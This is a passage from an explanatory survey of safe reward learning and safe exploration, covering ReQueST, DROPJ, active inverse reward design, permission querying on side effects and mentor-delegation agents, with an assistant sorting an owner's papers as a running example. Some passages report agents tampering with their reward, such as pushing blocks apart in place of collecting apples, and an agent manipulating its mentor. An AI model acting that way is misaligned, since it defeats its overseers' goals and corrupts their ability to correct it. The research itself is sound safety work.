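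5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with what the reward model treats as good and bad. Then let the agent plan with the simulator and the reward model.

Ideally, step 2 would pick the trajectory with the highest value of information, but that is intractable because the agent would have to work out how it would behave after every possible answer. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler goals and generate a separate trajectory for each.

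| The search looks for | Why a label helps |
|---|---|
| The most disagreement among the four networks | The answer is likely to change the reward model |
| The highest predicted reward | It exposes behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good |
| The lowest predicted reward | It adds examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data |
| The least similarity to anything already labelled | It covers gaps early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide |

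A search that pursued only these goals could produce nonsense, so ReQueST also rewards realism. It looks for the trajectory that maximises

J + λ × log p

where J is the score on the chosen goal, p is the trajectory's probability according to the simulator, and λ sets how much realism matters. Suppose a strange clip has a J of 3 and a log-probability of −10, and an ordinary one has a J of 1 and a log-probability of −1. With λ at 0.1, the strange clip wins by 2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.5, it loses by −2 to 0.5. In a car racing game, the best results came from trajectories that the simulator considered possible, and early attempts to optimise more freely gave clips that nobody could have interpreted.

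Reddy and colleagues illustrate the purpose of ReQueST with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from one group of people to another. Someone who wants the fewest deaths and someone who refuses to redirect harm agree whenever one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it, so labels from those cases can't distinguish the two value models. ReQueST would construct the rare case in which both tracks have people and the current one has more. The person's answer to this hypothetical case would distinguish the models without harming anyone.

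The clearest test of safety was a simple navigation task, in which the agent had to reach a goal area and avoid a trap in the upper right corner of a map. During training, the agent started in the lower left, so it almost never came near the trap. The researchers began with a few demonstrations, which showed neutral positions and then good ones farther up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated that going farther would be better, and the first trajectories with a high predicted reward ended in the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake. As more labels came in, the search for low rewards converged on the trap, and the search for disagreement concentrated along its edges.

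The final reward model recognised every unsafe state in the test data, although the agent hadn't visited any of them. When the researchers moved the agent's starting point next to the trap, it never fell in. Two versions trained on real trajectories from the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

This task was unusually easy for ReQueST because the researchers had programmed the rules of movement instead of learning them from recordings, and they let the search place the agent anywhere on the map. In the racing game, the simulator had to learn from recordings of random driving, and a random driver may leave the road. Reddy and colleagues suggest spreading that risk over many later tasks by reusing the simulator, or training it on safe demonstrations and past accidents. ReQueST also had no advantage in the environment where training took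 place, since reward models trained on real trajectories did as well or better there.

### Real people and learned simulators

All the users in the 2019 experiments were programs that knew the true reward. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with people as the users. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena from its own point of view and had to collect three apples. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

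Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid the edge, and the simulator learned from their recordings. Feedback took another ten hours. A contractor watched short simulated clips and used the mouse to draw a curve for each one, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. Building the simulator took 16 times as much human work as learning what people wanted in it.

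The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings of falls and repeated the training, the agent was about as safe as before, so it could learn to avoid the edge from recordings of contractors coming close to it without falling.

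A second version tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. The standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, so it learned to push the blocks apart and ignore the apples. The ReQueST agent learned from the contractors' curves instead, and was the only one able to do the task.

An agent can learn from near misses only if they exist. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is no near miss between holding the cup safely and breaking it. They suggest training on plastic cups and hoping that what the robot learns carries over to porcelain. Reading a private letter is similar, because an assistant that has read half of it has already done the harm. The method also assumes that people can recognise an unsafe state, and Rahtz and colleagues doubt that this will hold for future systems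 that tamper with their reward in ways people can't detect.

Even simulated tests put some burden on people. The exploration was monotonous, and during one round of feedback a delay in the interface gave contractors mild motion sickness.

A more recent method, DROPJ, has the user find the harmful outcomes. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object that ReQueST puts the user through a long cycle of labelling and retraining, with a computationally intensive search before each round. In DROPJ, the user drives a car around the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately steers it into unsafe situations. The program cuts the recordings into clips and shows them in pairs. For each pair, the user reports whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better.

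The reasons affect how strongly an answer counts. In one suggested setting, an answer has a weight of 1 if the rejected clip was unsafe, and 0.75 if both clips were safe and the user merely liked one more. The reward model uses the usual exponential answer model with β = 1, so a weight of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference fits a weight of 1, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's reward further down. If both clips are unsafe, the weight is 0.5, and the model learns nothing about which was worse. A version with several reasons improves on this by letting the user mark a collision as more serious than driving on grass.

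In tests with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that playing in the simulator greatly reduced computing time, and that giving reasons could make the deployed car significantly safer, though sometimes slower or less safe in another way. Relying on the user's understanding of the task instead of ReQueST's search saves effort, but a driver will stage only the accidents that come to mind. ReQueST's search for high predicted rewards can also find bad behaviour that nobody thought of, such as the trajectories into the corner of the map.

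DROPJ needs some harmful experience too. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that the recordings used to build the simulator should include past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier. Building the simulator for the harder of their two driving games took 42 hours on a computing cluster. As an example of the much larger requirements for richer settings, they mention V-JEPA 2, a recent learned simulator whose developers trained it on over a million hours of video before refining it with robot data.

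### Comparing reward functions in a safe setting

An agent can also ask which of several reward functions a person would prefer it to follow. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts with an example of how designers usually work. Alice is programming an assistant to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward function until the assistant picks the best flight on a sample list, a non-stop one for $7. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, but the sample list doesn't expose the omission. The next time, the assistant books a cheap overnight flight.

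An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, not as a complete description of it. It can infer only that she likes the behaviour this function produces on the sample list. Active inverse reward design learns more by also asking her about options that are not the best. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would select an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight one. Alice picks the first, and the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight without anyone having to take the wrong flight, because she has only compared entries on a list.

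The model of Alice's answers uses the same exponential formula, with reward functions as the options. Each option's value is the true reward of the behaviour it produces in the training setting. If the two flights are otherwise alike, the daytime one is better for Alice by $1, so with β at 1 she picks it 73% of the time. Someone who didn't mind flying overnight would find it worse by $2 and pick it 12% of the time. Her choice of the daytime flight therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes overnight flights this much, rather than not minding them, by about six.

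Comparing poor options can reveal much more than finding the best one. Five reward functions can be ranked in 120 ways, but there are only five possible answers to which one Alice thinks is best. The method chooses questions by expected information gain, building each one by repeatedly adding the most informative reward function. It can also fix most of the weights in a reward function and ask Alice to adjust the rest while she watches how the behaviour changes.

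Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight booking and on a grid where the agent had to approach some objects and avoid others. They measured regret in settings the agent had not seen in training. Small questions did better than full inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and choosing questions by information gain did much better than choosing them at random. Building questions step by step worked as well as searching through 10,000 random ones.

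A simulation produced the answers using the same formula and β as the agent's answer model, so these results show how well the method works when that model is exactly right. Real designers might find two bad behaviours hard to compare, and Mindermann and colleagues left tests with people to future work. If the training setting contains no overnight flights, the agent can't learn what Alice thinks of them from any question it asks.

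*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Liampas (2023), tries to overcome this by using more than one setting. The agent collects a batch of situations it has met in use and chooses one question, which the person answers separately for each situation. In a simulated grid, the older method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward function. With batches of ten situations, the new method identified it after one question, which required ten answers. When Liampas used only one answer for a whole batch, the probabilities never settled on a reward function. In a test that added new features with every batch, the agent needed about 40 answers.

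The situations in a batch come from actual use, however, so the agent may encounter a new feature before anyone has told it whether that feature is good or bad. To limit the damage, it plans cautiously. It samples reward functions from its current probabilities and scores each state by its average reward across the sample minus a multiple of the variance, or by its lowest reward in the sample.

The amount of caution is hard to set. Suppose four sampled reward functions give one state 10, 10, 10 and 6, and give another state 5 every time. The first state has an average of 9 and a variance of 3. If the agent subtracts the variance once, the first state scores 6 and the agent prefers it. If the agent subtracts the variance 100 times, the first state scores −291, and the agent prefers the second state although the first is better under every sampled reward function. It would even prefer a state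 certain to be worth −50. Liampas warns that an agent this cautious can choose a harmful action because it is sure how bad the action is. Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance of reward and certainty among the four cautious rules in the experiments. The answers in these tests came from a simulation that knew the true reward function.

### Changing nothing without permission

In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed a stricter rule in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. Their robot divides the features of its surroundings into three groups. It may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked ones, such as a vase that its user has told it to leave alone. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. It therefore learns from its user that a side effect is harmful, without causing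 it.

Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which plan would be best under each possible combination of permissions, and ignores any feature that none of these plans would change. If it may ask only once, about a limited number of features, it then picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question.

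A small example shows how this works. A robot has to reach a switch across a room and can take one of four routes:

- over the rug and past a chair that it has to move, which takes 10 minutes
- over the rug only, which takes 12 minutes
- through a closed door, which takes 14 minutes
- around everything, which takes 20 minutes and changes nothing

It may ask about two of the three features.

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Its route | Route after the best other question | Regret |
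|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and chair | Only the door is free | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Rug and door | Only the rug and chair are free | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Chair and door | Only the rug and chair are free | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The robot should ask about the rug and the door. A greedy method would look at the fastest route and ask about the rug and the chair, which would leave the robot with the slowest route if the user is fond of the rug. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. The greedy method often found the best question when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. As that number rose, it did worse than the other approach, until the robot could ask about nearly all of them.

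This method works best if the robot already has a safe plan, like the 20-minute route, and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has no safe plan. The robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user that it can't do the job. Choosing the questions requires a prior probability that each feature is free.

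Suppose both possible routes cross a carpet. One also requires moving a box, and the other requires opening a door. The carpet has a 0.5 probability of being free, and the box and door each have a 0.6 probability. A robot that checks the likeliest permissions first will start with the box and ask 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the carpet reduces the average to 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions. If the carpet is locked, both routes fail and the robot can stop. If it is free, the robot asks about the box, and about the door only if the box is locked.

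The 2020 algorithm finds the better order by keeping two lists. The first contains the routes, and when the robot learns that a feature is locked, it crosses off every route that needs that feature. The second contains the smallest sets of features that would block all the routes if locked. In this example, those sets are the carpet alone and the box together with the door. When the robot learns that a feature is free, it crosses off every set containing that feature. If the first list is empty, no safe plan exists, and if the second is empty, the robot has found one. A feature's score is the probability that it is free times the share of sets this would cross off, plus the probability that it is locked times the share of routes this would cross off. The carpet scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

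This simple score can mislead the robot when permission is unlikely. If the carpet is free with a probability of 0.9 but the box and the door with a probability of only 0.1 each, the carpet still scores highest, and the robot asks 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the box and the door first would lower the average to 2.09, because both are probably locked. A second version of the algorithm estimates how many questions remain under each outcome and chooses the better order in this case. Zhang and colleagues found that both versions asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy in simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets. Computing the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

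A robot that asks permission doesn't need to estimate how bad a side effect would be, and it won't change something it shouldn't even if its algorithm picks poor questions. But this protection covers only the features on the robot's list. A robot that tracks only the positions of objects would treat reading its owner's letters as harmless if it put them back in order, so it wouldn't ask first. Its designers would have to include a feature such as "who has seen the contents", which they would think of only if they already suspected that the letters might be private.

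Both algorithms also assume that permissions are independent, so the robot learns nothing about other drawers from a "no" about one. Real permissions are often correlated, and a robot that ignores this will ask more questions than it needs to, though it will still be safe.

### When people misjudge what they imagine

These substitutes work only if people judge an imagined outcome roughly as they would judge the real one, but the two judgments can differ. People tend to say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the money is their own, which economists call "hypothetical bias". An owner might similarly say that sorting the papers sounds helpful and then be upset to find old love letters in a labelled folder.

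The experiments described here don't measure the gap between how people judge a simulated outcome and how they would react to the real one. In the tests of ReQueST in 2019 and of both versions of active inverse reward design, simulated users took their answers from the true reward function, so a gap was impossible. Rahtz and colleagues used human contractors, but gave them instructions about which states to mark down. Their curves show that people can recognise an edge in a simulated picture, but not that they know in advance how they would feel about an outcome. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured how well the car drove, how safe it was, and what the method required of users and computers. They did not compare a user's opinion of a simulated crash with the same user's reaction to a crash outside the simulator.

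For the box, the assistant can at least calculate how large the gap would have to be to change which experiment is better. Let g be the probability that an owner with private papers agrees to E3 and regrets it later. When that happens, the assistant files papers it should have left unread, so the net value of E3 falls from 9 to 9 − 7g. This is still above the 6 for actually reading the papers as long as g is below 3/7, or about 43%, so the gap would have to be large to make the hypothetical question the worse choice.

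The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Some owners who need their records may dislike the idea of an assistant reading them, although they wouldn't mind if it happened. If they answer "leave them alone", the assistant takes them for owners with private papers and shreds the records. Let h be the probability of this answer under R. Shredding is the right response only if 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.3 × h × 100, so h has to be below 1 in 30. If h is 10%, the probability of R after this answer is 23%, far above the 1 in 11 at which shredding becomes worse than doing nothing. The assistant should follow up by asking whether the owner still needs the papers, which the owner can answer without imagining anything because the question is about the present.

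Real consequences, like the real money in Ray and colleagues' gambling experiments, may help narrow the gap. E3 has some real consequence if the owner understands it as an offer, because an owner who says yes can expect the assistant to start reading. People have less reason to think hard about their answer when a question concerns a distant or unlikely outcome.

An assistant could also measure the gap between its own user's predicted and actual reactions. It might ask how the user would feel about having their books arranged by colour, rearrange one shelf, and compare the reaction with the prediction. After enough comparisons, it could build the typical error into its answer model. But it can make these comparisons only for outcomes that are safe to bring about, and people who accurately predict their feelings about a bookshelf may still mispredict their feelings about a breach of privacy.

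## What can an agent safely try when some mistakes cannot be undone?

An assistant that arranges a shelf of books in a way the owner dislikes can put them back, but it can't restore tax records it has shredded. Most mathematical guarantees for learning by trial and error cover only mistakes that can be undone. Under these guarantees, an agent's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. An agent can make many serious mistakes and still meet this standard if a long run of good rounds outweighs them, but no such run is possible after a mistake that spoils every later round.

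*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent has two actions, a and b. Action a earns 1 per round and changes nothing. Action b leads to a trap, a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second world the two actions are swapped, and the agent cannot know which world it is in before its first move. An agent that tries each action once to learn what it does will fall into the trap in either world. An agent that chooses its first move by coin flip loses about half the possible reward on average, which is 500 over 1,000 rounds and 500,000 over a million. Its average loss per round therefore never shrinks, and no other algorithm does better in whichever of the two worlds is worse for it.

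Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming either that there are no traps (states from which the agent cannot recover) or that the agent returns to its starting point after each episode. A third approach judges the agent only by how well it does from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent stuck in a trap then counts as a success, because no other action available there would do better. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for episodes in sufficiently general environments explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

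### Safe eventually or safe for life

Even an agent that learned values correctly could not be certain of never doing terrible harm, according to a 2019 post by Michael Cohen, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. His argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose an agent correctly recognises evidence of what humanity would want on reflection. It can then learn almost any utility function, depending on what it observes.
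2. Some finite sequence of observations would therefore convince it that everyone would be better off dead.
3. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory. The chance that they flip exactly the bits needed to produce that sequence is tiny, but it is more than zero.
4. So nobody can prove that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

Cohen still expects such an agent to be asymptotically safe, meaning safe in the long run, because the share of flipped bits should settle at a low level that a competent learner can allow for. He is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, but he is concerned about whether designers can aim for any formal result stronger than asymptotic safety.

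One commenter replied that the title is too strong, since Cohen had shown only that stronger results don't exist yet. If the world is a Markov decision process, it may be possible to prove that an agent is close to optimal by a certain time, with specific figures for how close and how probable. The commenter doubted that this would extend to environments in general. Another pointed out that an event can be possible and still have probability 0, like drawing exactly 1 at random from all the numbers between 0 and 1. This doesn't answer Cohen, because a finite pattern of independent bit flips always has a positive probability. The same commenter also suggested that an agent with more data would need more false data to change its mind. This is a better reply, because the danger could then fall over time. If the risk of a fatal error is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the total stays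 below 2% however long the agent runs. If it remains at 1% a year, the total reaches 63% after a century.

Asymptotic safety also provides no protection early on, when a value learner knows least. Kosoy replied in the discussion that an agent can have more than asymptotic safety if it can hand decisions to a mentor.

### Delegating to someone who knows

In the earliest version of this idea, Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent doesn't know how its environment works or what the person values. A mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, knows both. In each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the mentor and observes the mentor's choice. These choices are the agent's evidence about what the person values.

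The mentor may make mistakes of the kind that the exponential answer model allows, but must be more reliable the further ahead the agent plans. With a planning horizon of t rounds, the reliability parameter β must grow faster than t^(2/3). In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a trap, one earns nothing and one earns 1. For a horizon of a million rounds, t^(2/3) is 10,000, and the mentor's chance of stepping into the trap has to be around e^(−10,000) or less. The mentor needs only a slight preference for the action that earns 1 over the one that earns nothing.

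Kosoy proves that a Bayesian agent will obtain nearly all the achievable value as the horizon grows if the true hypothesis is on the agent's list, which may be infinite, and the mentor is reliable enough under every hypothesis on the list. In the example, the mentor alone might waste nearly half the rounds and so obtain only about half of that value, whereas the agent learns to take the useful action every time. To learn this, the agent delegates to the mentor on the order of t^(2/3) times in t rounds, or about 10,000 times in a million if we ignore constant factors.

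A reader's comment on the post explains where the exponent comes from. The agent delegates when acting alone has an expected loss above t^(−1/x)/β, where x sets how cautious it is. Over t rounds, the agent then loses up to about t^((x−1)/x)/β by acting alone. It delegates up to about t^(2/x) times, and loses about 1/β each time because the mentor is imperfect. The two totals are equal when x is 3, and each is then t^(2/3)/β. The loss therefore vanishes only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

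Kosoy also allows for a mentor who becomes "corrupt", for example because the agent has manipulated them. The proof then requires the mentor to avoid corruption as if the agent would do its worst once the mentor was corrupted. Kosoy considers this assumption much too strong. If the mentor is unsure how the world works, the agent does about as well as possible according to the mentor's own beliefs. An assistant would therefore shred old tax records if its owner wrongly thought that nobody would ever ask for them.

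In the 2019 version, the agent can see the reward and is unsure only about what its actions lead to. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take a best action with at least some small probability, such as 1%. Otherwise the mentor can choose among safe actions at random, because the agent no longer relies on the mentor's preferences to learn which safe actions are better. The first condition is stricter than in the 2017 version, which let the mentor enter a trap with a tiny probability. The result covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

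The 2019 agent works in intervals. At the start of each, it draws a hypothesis from its current probabilities and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates if not. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. With a horizon of t rounds, it delegates on the order of t^(1/4) times, and its average regret shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4). Ignoring constant factors, a million rounds would require about 32 delegations, compared with 10,000 when only the mentor knows the reward. The constants can be large, however, and having ten times as many hypotheses makes the bounds on delegations and average regret at least 32 times looser.

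According to MIRI, the method can also protect the agent from tampering with its reward or advice, and in one variant the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor couldn't handle alone. But a value learner can't simply adopt the less demanding version, because it is still trying to learn the reward.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Kosoy's 2019 agent needs a finite list of hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, in which no situation has to recur. The paper's agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share b of the total probability, such as 95%. By default, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those worlds. It also estimates the reward the mentor would get, using a world model and a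 model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs. It hands the decision to the mentor if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any event within a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The proof imagines a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until then, the two worlds predict the same observations, so the evidence can't change the ratio of their probabilities. Such confounding usually hinders learning, but here it keeps the agent cautious. If b is high enough, the twin stays in the agent's set of models, and any action that causes the event is worth 0 in the worst case. The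 agent therefore picks another action or lets the mentor decide.

The chance that the protection fails is at most

(1 − b) / (prior probability of the twin)

If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, b has to be 99.999999% to bring this below 1%. At b = 95%, the formula gives no protection unless the twin's prior is above 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over, which would raise the probability of the true world.

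They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to 0, but they give no formula for how long either takes. The agent can outperform the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to pick the better one more than half the time. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists, and that the agent sees its rewards. Running the agent exactly is intractable unless the list of models is very simple.

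This protection can prevent useful experiments because it applies to every unprecedented event in the class. A sufficiently pessimistic assistant would not be the first to ask an unusual question or put the box in the hall, however harmless that is. The protection also lapses once an event has happened. If the mentor opens one private letter by mistake, "someone opens a private letter" has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent opening another.

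### Ask when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't use Bayesian inference, which is often too demanding to compute. In each of T rounds, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent's overall chance is the product of its payoffs. A 99.9% chance in every round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. Average risk per round is therefore an inadequate measure, so Plaut and colleagues require the total gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's to shrink to zero as T grows.

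The agent never sees its payoffs, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It relies instead on local generalization, the assumption that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Copying the action then loses at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.002.

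Even so, no algorithm works in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor on a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is certain to avoid one. In their proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another, so it has to guess in any section where it has never asked.

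Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and an L of 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. A wrong guess adds at most 1 in 20,000 to the risk of catastrophe in that round, and half that on average. But at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the agent guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Although each mistake adds little risk, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of those rounds is only about 1 in 77,000.

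The agent can escape this result if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Suppose the owner shreds every paper older than some cut-off age. Each answer narrows the range where the cut-off can lie, whereas in the impossibility proof the safe action can change from section to section without any pattern. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity in two ways:

- **Littlestone dimension** is roughly the number of wrong predictions that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite, the agent can succeed whatever situations arise.
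- **VC dimension** is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. For a cut-off it is 1, because no cut-off would shred the newer of two papers and keep the older. If it is finite, the agent can succeed as long as the situations are not too concentrated.

The cut-off rule shows why the second condition needs that proviso. An adversary could always hand the assistant a paper whose age falls between the newest one it knows to shred and the oldest one it knows to keep, so the assistant would have to guess every time. If papers of all ages turn up at random, few fall in that gap, which shrinks as the assistant learns.

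For a class like this, the agent follows a simple procedure:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and draws one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. On a small random share of rounds it asks the mentor, and reduces the weights of the policies that disagreed.
3. On every other round, it looks for a past situation close to the present one in which the mentor took the action that the drawn policy recommends.
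4. If it finds one, it acts. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

Whether a situation is familiar depends on the action the agent is considering. Before shredding a bank statement, the assistant needs to have seen the owner shred something similar, even if it has seen the owner file a hundred similar papers. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each mistake.

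In the 2024 paper, the agent's only goal was to avoid catastrophe, and the mentor's choices were judged on the situations the agent faced. The 2025 paper covers irreversible dynamics, where actions determine which situations come next and the agent never returns to the start. The agent must also earn a high reward. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward on its own path with the mentor's on the mentor's path, so if the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, the reward it loses in every later round counts against it. They split this difference, called regret, into two parts, one for ending up in worse situations than the mentor and one for choosing worse actions in those situations. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the gap between agent and mentor in the catastrophe problem. Since that gap shrinks to zero, the average regret per round does too, with no change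 to the familiar-or-ask rule.

This agent doesn't use rewards, so it would behave the same way whatever the reward function was. It can therefore do nearly as well as the mentor under every value model at once. If the owner is the mentor, the assistant can do nearly as well as the owner whether the papers are clutter (T), records (R) or private (P).

However, the agent must tell which situations are similar, and situations that look alike can differ in ways that matter. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. The two usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent's measure of distance has to treat them as far apart. A tax return and its photocopy pose the same problem for the assistant. The proofs assume that the agent measures these distances perfectly, and the 2025 paper notes that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations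 is still a major open problem.

### What it costs and what the mentor must know

The table shows how often each agent would ask over a million rounds if we ignore constant and logarithmic factors. For the last two, n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| Agent | Sees the reward? | What the mentor must do | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2017 | No | Almost never enter a trap, and prefer better actions | 10,000 |
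| Kosoy, 2019 | Yes | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take a best action | 32 |
| Cohen and Hutter, 2020 | Yes | Not cause the catastrophe | No finite figure |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | No | Avoid catastrophe | 100,000 if n = 1; 720,000 if n = 10 |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | No | Avoid catastrophe and earn a good reward | 32,000 if n = 1; 530,000 if n = 10 |

The last two agents ask so often because they have to cover the space of situations with examples, and that space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, the 2025 agent would still be asking in more than half the rounds after a million. With every constant set to 1, the 2024 safety bound gives a probability above 1, and so places no limit on the agent's additional risk of catastrophe, until T reaches about 10⁴². The actual risk may be much lower than these worst-case bounds. Plaut and colleagues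 say that their 2025 algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of requests.

All five agents need someone who already knows how to stay safe. Kosoy explains in the 2017 post why this is unavoidable. If an action is a trap in one world and essential in another, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand shows which world it is in, no agent can guarantee a good result. The assistant has the same problem when deciding whether to read the papers. The owner can settle the question, but a professional house clearer who has never met the owner would also be guessing.

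The mentor must be able to act safely but doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who watches and steps in may fail to see that a complicated series of actions will end badly, even though they would never carry it out themselves. This favours asking a mentor what to do over asking them to veto the agent's plans.

Delegation may also teach the agent little about the reasons for a choice. If the assistant lets the owner decide about the box, an owner who needs the records will file them, and an owner with clutter or private papers will shred them. The decision is right in every case, and the assistant learns as much as it would from asking whether the owner still needs the papers (E1), but it can't tell T from P. If the shredder later breaks and the only alternative is an open recycling bin, the assistant has to ask again. It could work out the answer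 itself if it knew why the owner shredded the last box. The agent in Kosoy's three-action example also succeeds by repeating the mentor's most frequent action, without needing to know what the action is good for.

Some writers argue that a very capable system trained only to imitate people could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six such arguments and reject them. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, an imitator is limited by what the people it imitates know.

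### Trials that can be undone

An agent without a mentor can try actions it can reverse. The assistant can put the papers in a sealed bag instead of the shredder and wait to see whether the owner looks for them. This distinguishes R from the other two models without destroying anything, provided the assistant waits long enough. If the owner needs the records once a year, a month in the bag shows very little, and shredding them then would still be a mistake.

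To use such trials, an agent has to know what it can undo. Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) that infers this from the order of recorded events. If one state always comes before another, the agent concludes that it can't return from the second to the first. The method has no formal regret guarantee. In another approach they describe, by Maillard and colleagues (2019), the agent asks for help through trial runs from its current state. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of runs grow in proportion to time.

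Small trials limit the damage but don't reverse it. If the harm under P is proportional to the number of sheets the assistant reads, reading one sheet instead of ten reduces the harm from 40 to 4. If the owner mainly minds that somebody looked, the harm is nearly 40 either way. The assistant also learns less from one sheet. If a quarter of the sheets in a private box are recognisably private, it will see none of those 75% of the time when it reads one sheet, but only about 6% of the time when it reads ten. The trials that do the least harm under P therefore tend to provide the least evidence for it.

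People learn from mistakes that are bad but not fatal. Plaut and colleagues mention someone who becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning, and suggest that agents could learn caution this way without a mentor, though their present model doesn't include it. To learn this way, an agent would need to know that a small mistake resembles the large one it wants to avoid, and that the small one is survivable.

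Participants in the discussion of Cohen's post disagreed about how often this kind of learning is possible. One suggested assuming that the mentor never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. Another replied that this is usually impossible in the real world. The response was that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences. Both may be right, because every action changes something permanently, and whether that change is important depends on what people value.

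Kosoy's 2019 definition of a trap makes this dependence explicit, because it counts an action as safe only if it doesn't reduce the long-run value. By that definition, a single loss of 100 isn't a trap, however painful, because it disappears in the average over a long enough future. Losing records that the owner would miss every year is a trap. An agent can't apply this test until it knows which outcomes matter, while a test based only on physical states gives the wrong answer for the box:

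| Trial | Can the assistant put things back? | Lasting harm under T | Lasting harm under R | Lasting harm under P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the sealed box to the hall | Yes | No | No | No |
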